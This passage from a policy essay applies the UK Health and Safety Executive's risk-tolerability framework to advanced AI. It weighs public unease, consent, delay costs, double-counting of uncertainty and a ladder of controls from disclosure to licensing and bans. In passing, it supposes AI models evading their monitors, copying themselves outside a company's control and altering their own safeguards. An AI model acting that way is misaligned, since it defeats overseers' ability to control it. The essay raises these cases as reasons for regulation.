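A disaster could also destroy trust in the authorities, which was HSE's main worry about societal concerns. AISI's warning is now public. If a model later killed people because nobody could control it, ministers would have been warned in writing, like the manager at Lyme Bay. They would struggle to persuade anyone that the authorities had done their job.

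### Making public consent a condition

Some campaigners would go further and require public agreement in advance. In October 2025 a large group that included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

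These two conditions closely resemble HSE's two grounds for a ban, which are unreliable controls and society's doubt that anyone should run the risk. But the statement shifts the burden of proof by requiring society's agreement before an activity goes ahead, whereas HSE allows the activity unless society objects.

Suppose that, after a proper public debate, 40% of people want companies to develop superintelligence, 35% do not and 25% are unsure. HSE could hardly say that society as a whole doubted whether anyone should run the risk, so there would be no ban on that ground. The signatories' ban would continue, however, because there would hardly be strong public buy-in. Both outcomes would be the same if most people were indifferent.

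Requiring consent is reasonable when a mistake could affect everyone and nobody could reverse it. But the statement does not define "strong" or specify which public must agree. The British could agree to something that most Indians oppose, although both would bear the risk. Consent also depends on what people believe they are agreeing to. A public that had heard only about medical breakthroughs might readily approve a system that most scientists thought was out of control, so the statement also needs its first condition.

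### Why opinion may be a poor guide

Poll results on AI depend heavily on wording, so a government that regulated whenever concern passed some level would let whoever wrote the questions decide whether to regulate.

Companies have as much reason as campaigners to influence the answers. They can promise cures and jobs, or hire people with good connections in government. Burnham said some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. They may be sincerely worried, but a large company could also hope for rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

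Delaying AI would also have an economic cost. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to annual output in its first year and about another £38 billion each year after that, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If regulation delayed all of this by one year, output would be about £38 billion lower in each of the ten years, or £380 billion in total. At the 2009 value of preventing a fatality (VPF) of £1.59 million, this loss is equivalent to about 240,000 deaths.

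Britain has about 69 million people, so a year's delay would be worth its cost if it had about a 1 in 300 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill them all. The first imaginary expert, who put the risk at 1 in 100, would accept the delay only if it removed at least a third of the danger. The second, who put the whole risk at 1 in 100,000, would reject it. But £380 billion is an upper estimate for AI of every kind. If businesses could keep using existing models while a regulator examined new ones, and the delay cost a tenth as much, a 1 in 3,000 chance would be enough. The calculation ignores AI's medical benefits and everyone who lives outside Britain or is not yet born.

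It is also unclear who would weigh public concern about AI. HSE could do this for gas and canoeing because it was responsible for them or advised the ministers who were. No equivalent body exists for AI, so unease may lead to action from whichever regulator feels the most pressure, or from none. The committee thought the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which AI risks society should accept. That would make ministers responsible, but they would still have to work out what the public's unease means.

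### Evidence, value judgement or distrust

People who say they are uneasy about advanced AI may have noticed a danger, may think it wrong to run the risk, or may not trust those in charge. Each possibility calls for a different response.

| What the unease may be | How to find out | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Ask what people have seen that the experts have not | Investigate, test the model and protect whistleblowers |
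| A value judgement | Ask whether they would still object if scientists agreed that the risk was small | Let Parliament decide what risk is acceptable |
| A sign of distrust | Ask whether they would accept the model if an independent body had checked it | Give independent examiners access and real powers |

The value of unease as evidence depends on the information behind it. An engineer who has watched a model evade its monitors knows something that AISI may not, just as the two instructors who complained about the Lyme Bay centre knew it had no flares. A worker may also be the first to notice that a scheduling system is pushing drivers to skip their breaks. But most people have no private information about whether the next model will escape human control and must rely on the news, so their fear that it will adds almost nothing to what experts have already said.

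People do not need inside information to make a value judgement. Someone may think that no private company should take even a 1 in a million chance with everyone's lives, and better tests would not remove that objection. The psychologist Paul Slovic's defence of public attitudes applies best to judgements of this kind, while Cass Sunstein's warning about factual errors applies mainly when unease is treated as evidence of risk.

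Distrust can be reasonable even if the model is safe, because people outside the company cannot tell that it is. Tests that find no faults will not reassure them if the company ran the tests itself, but the same result from an independent body might, particularly if that body has found faults before and made companies correct them.

Ministers who mistake one kind of unease for another will probably choose the wrong remedy. If they treat a moral objection as distrust, they may spend years explaining the plan to people who already understand it and still oppose it. Treating a warning about a real hazard as distrust would be more dangerous, because the government might reassure the public without removing the hazard.

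### Counting uncertainty twice

HSE's framework can make rules stricter twice because of the same uncertainty. It treats uncertainty and societal concern as separate reasons for stricter rules, but people are often concerned about a hazard because it is hard to judge. This weakness matters much more for AI than it did for gas.

Suppose that an accident with a certain model would kill 1,000 people and that a safeguard would prevent it. The experts' middle estimate of the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, but they disagree, so the regulator uses a more cautious figure of 1 in 1,000. It then applies the legal margin for gross disproportion, which it sets at ten, and finally triples the result because the public is worried. With a VPF of £1 million, the most that the developer would have to spend on the safeguard rises as follows:

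| Step | Maximum yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Middle estimate of the risk | £10,000 |
| Cautious estimate of the risk | £1 million |
| Margin of ten for gross disproportion | £10 million |
| Tripling for public concern | £30 million |

If people are worried mainly because the experts disagree, the last step is a mistake, because the regulator already allowed for that disagreement when it raised the estimate a hundredfold. If they are worried because the company will keep the profits while other people bear the risk, the last step may be justified, because the earlier steps don't account for fairness. The margin of ten may already include some allowance for concern, if the regulator widened it because an accident could kill many people.

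A second kind of double counting could occur after an official warning. Newspapers around the world reported AISI's letter. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), for example, reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". If a poll in January finds that more people fear losing control of AI, many of them may have got the idea from the letter. Ministers who cited the poll as further evidence of danger would be counting AISI's opinion twice.

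The regulator can avoid both mistakes by recording its allowance for uncertainty separately from any allowance for fairness or consent, and giving a reason for each. It can also ask a sample of the public how worried they would be if scientists agreed on a low figure for the risk. Any worry that remains is probably about something other than uncertainty. HSE intended its bias towards safety to reflect "a proper judgement of the degree of caution needed", and a regulator cannot make that judgement without knowing which concerns it has already allowed for.

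### What calm opinion would show

If public fear is poor evidence of how dangerous a model is, so is the absence of fear. Radon, for example, is dangerous but worries few people. People may also stop worrying about AI simply because they get used to it, even as the systems become more capable.

The public may also not know about a risk, because a company can use a new model for months on its own research before announcing it. The business committee found that Britain has insufficient controls on such internal use. A regulator that waited for public concern would therefore miss the period when such a model might first escape control.

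Calm opinion is more relevant to values and trust. If a representative group of people heard the arguments, understood that nobody could measure the risk, and still thought the benefits justified it, Parliament would have a good reason to allow the activity. It would still need the developer to control the danger, because public consent doesn't reduce the risk.

### A new model on HSE's ladder

Suppose a company plans to train a model in Britain more capable than any before it, and to use it first to automate the company's own AI research. Under HSE's approach, each stricter control needs a better reason.

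Disclosure is the easiest measure to justify. The company would publish its safety plans, its test results and an account of anything that went wrong. Ordinary distrust is enough reason to require this, because it places little burden on the company and people cannot judge a company that tells them nothing. The company should not have to publish details that would help someone steal the model or build a weapon with it, but it could give those to AISI in confidence.

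The company might also have to notify the authorities before it starts training, and again if there is an incident. This would address the concern that ministers might first hear of a danger from the news. After the incident in July, Onwurah had to ask the government what reporting requirements existed. Requiring notification does not depend on agreement about how likely harm is. Laboratories that do the riskier kinds of genetic modification already have to notify HSE. Public worry about a new technology is a good enough reason for the authorities to want to know who is working on it.

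General unease would not justify requiring a company to produce a safety case, because the company needs to know which dangers to address. The requirement should depend on there being at least one plausible route to disaster, such as the model copying itself to computers outside the company's control. Fear of unemployment, however widespread, would not be enough.

AISI's letter suggests that the company would struggle to write its safety case. According to Faisal, AISI saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems. The company might instead try to show that the model could not cause a disaster even if it misbehaved, for example because it was not connected to the internet. HSE prefers designs that avoid a hazard over designs that rely on safeguards working every time. It said in 2001 that it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl,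 in which a loss of cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction and worsen the overheating. A regulator might similarly refuse a design in which the model could alter its own safeguards.

Under a licensing system, the company could not begin until a regulator had agreed. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, recommends licences for the most advanced general-purpose systems and would make the developer prove that a system is suitable for release. The imaginary model would need its licence earlier, because the company would use the model internally before any release. The R Street Institute's *Balancing Risk and Reward* warns that licensing could stifle innovation through delays and compliance costs.

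Public unease matters most in deciding whether to require a licence as well as a safety case. A safety case already deals with the danger as far as anyone understands it. A licence also takes the final decision away from the company. The best reasons for doing this are that the people who would bear the risk have no say in the company's decisions and do not trust it to put their safety before its profits. These reasons apply only if a failure could harm a great many people or be irreversible, so a firm building a small model to sort invoices should not need a licence.

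A ban on training the model could rest on either of HSE's two grounds. If the company could not show that any control would work reliably, the regulator could refuse a licence for this model without having to consider public opinion. The refusal would not prohibit the whole field, and the company could apply again with better evidence.

The other ground for a ban is that society thinks nobody should run the risk, even with the best available controls. Parliament would have to decide this after a debate in which people heard what benefits they would give up, and it should set a date for reviewing the ban. If MPs adopted the signatories' version, a ban until the public agreed, they would also have to decide how to measure that agreement.

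This assumes the company trains the model in Britain. Most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, where a British licence would not apply. Britain could restrict the sale of a foreign model in Britain, but it could do little about one that anybody can download, and nothing about an accident during training abroad. HSE similarly concluded in 2001 that countries would have to work together to control the release of genetically modified organisms. Independent checks under the Manchester Compact could help if the United States and China agreed to them, but Burnham's four guardrails do not include a licence or a power to stop a training run.
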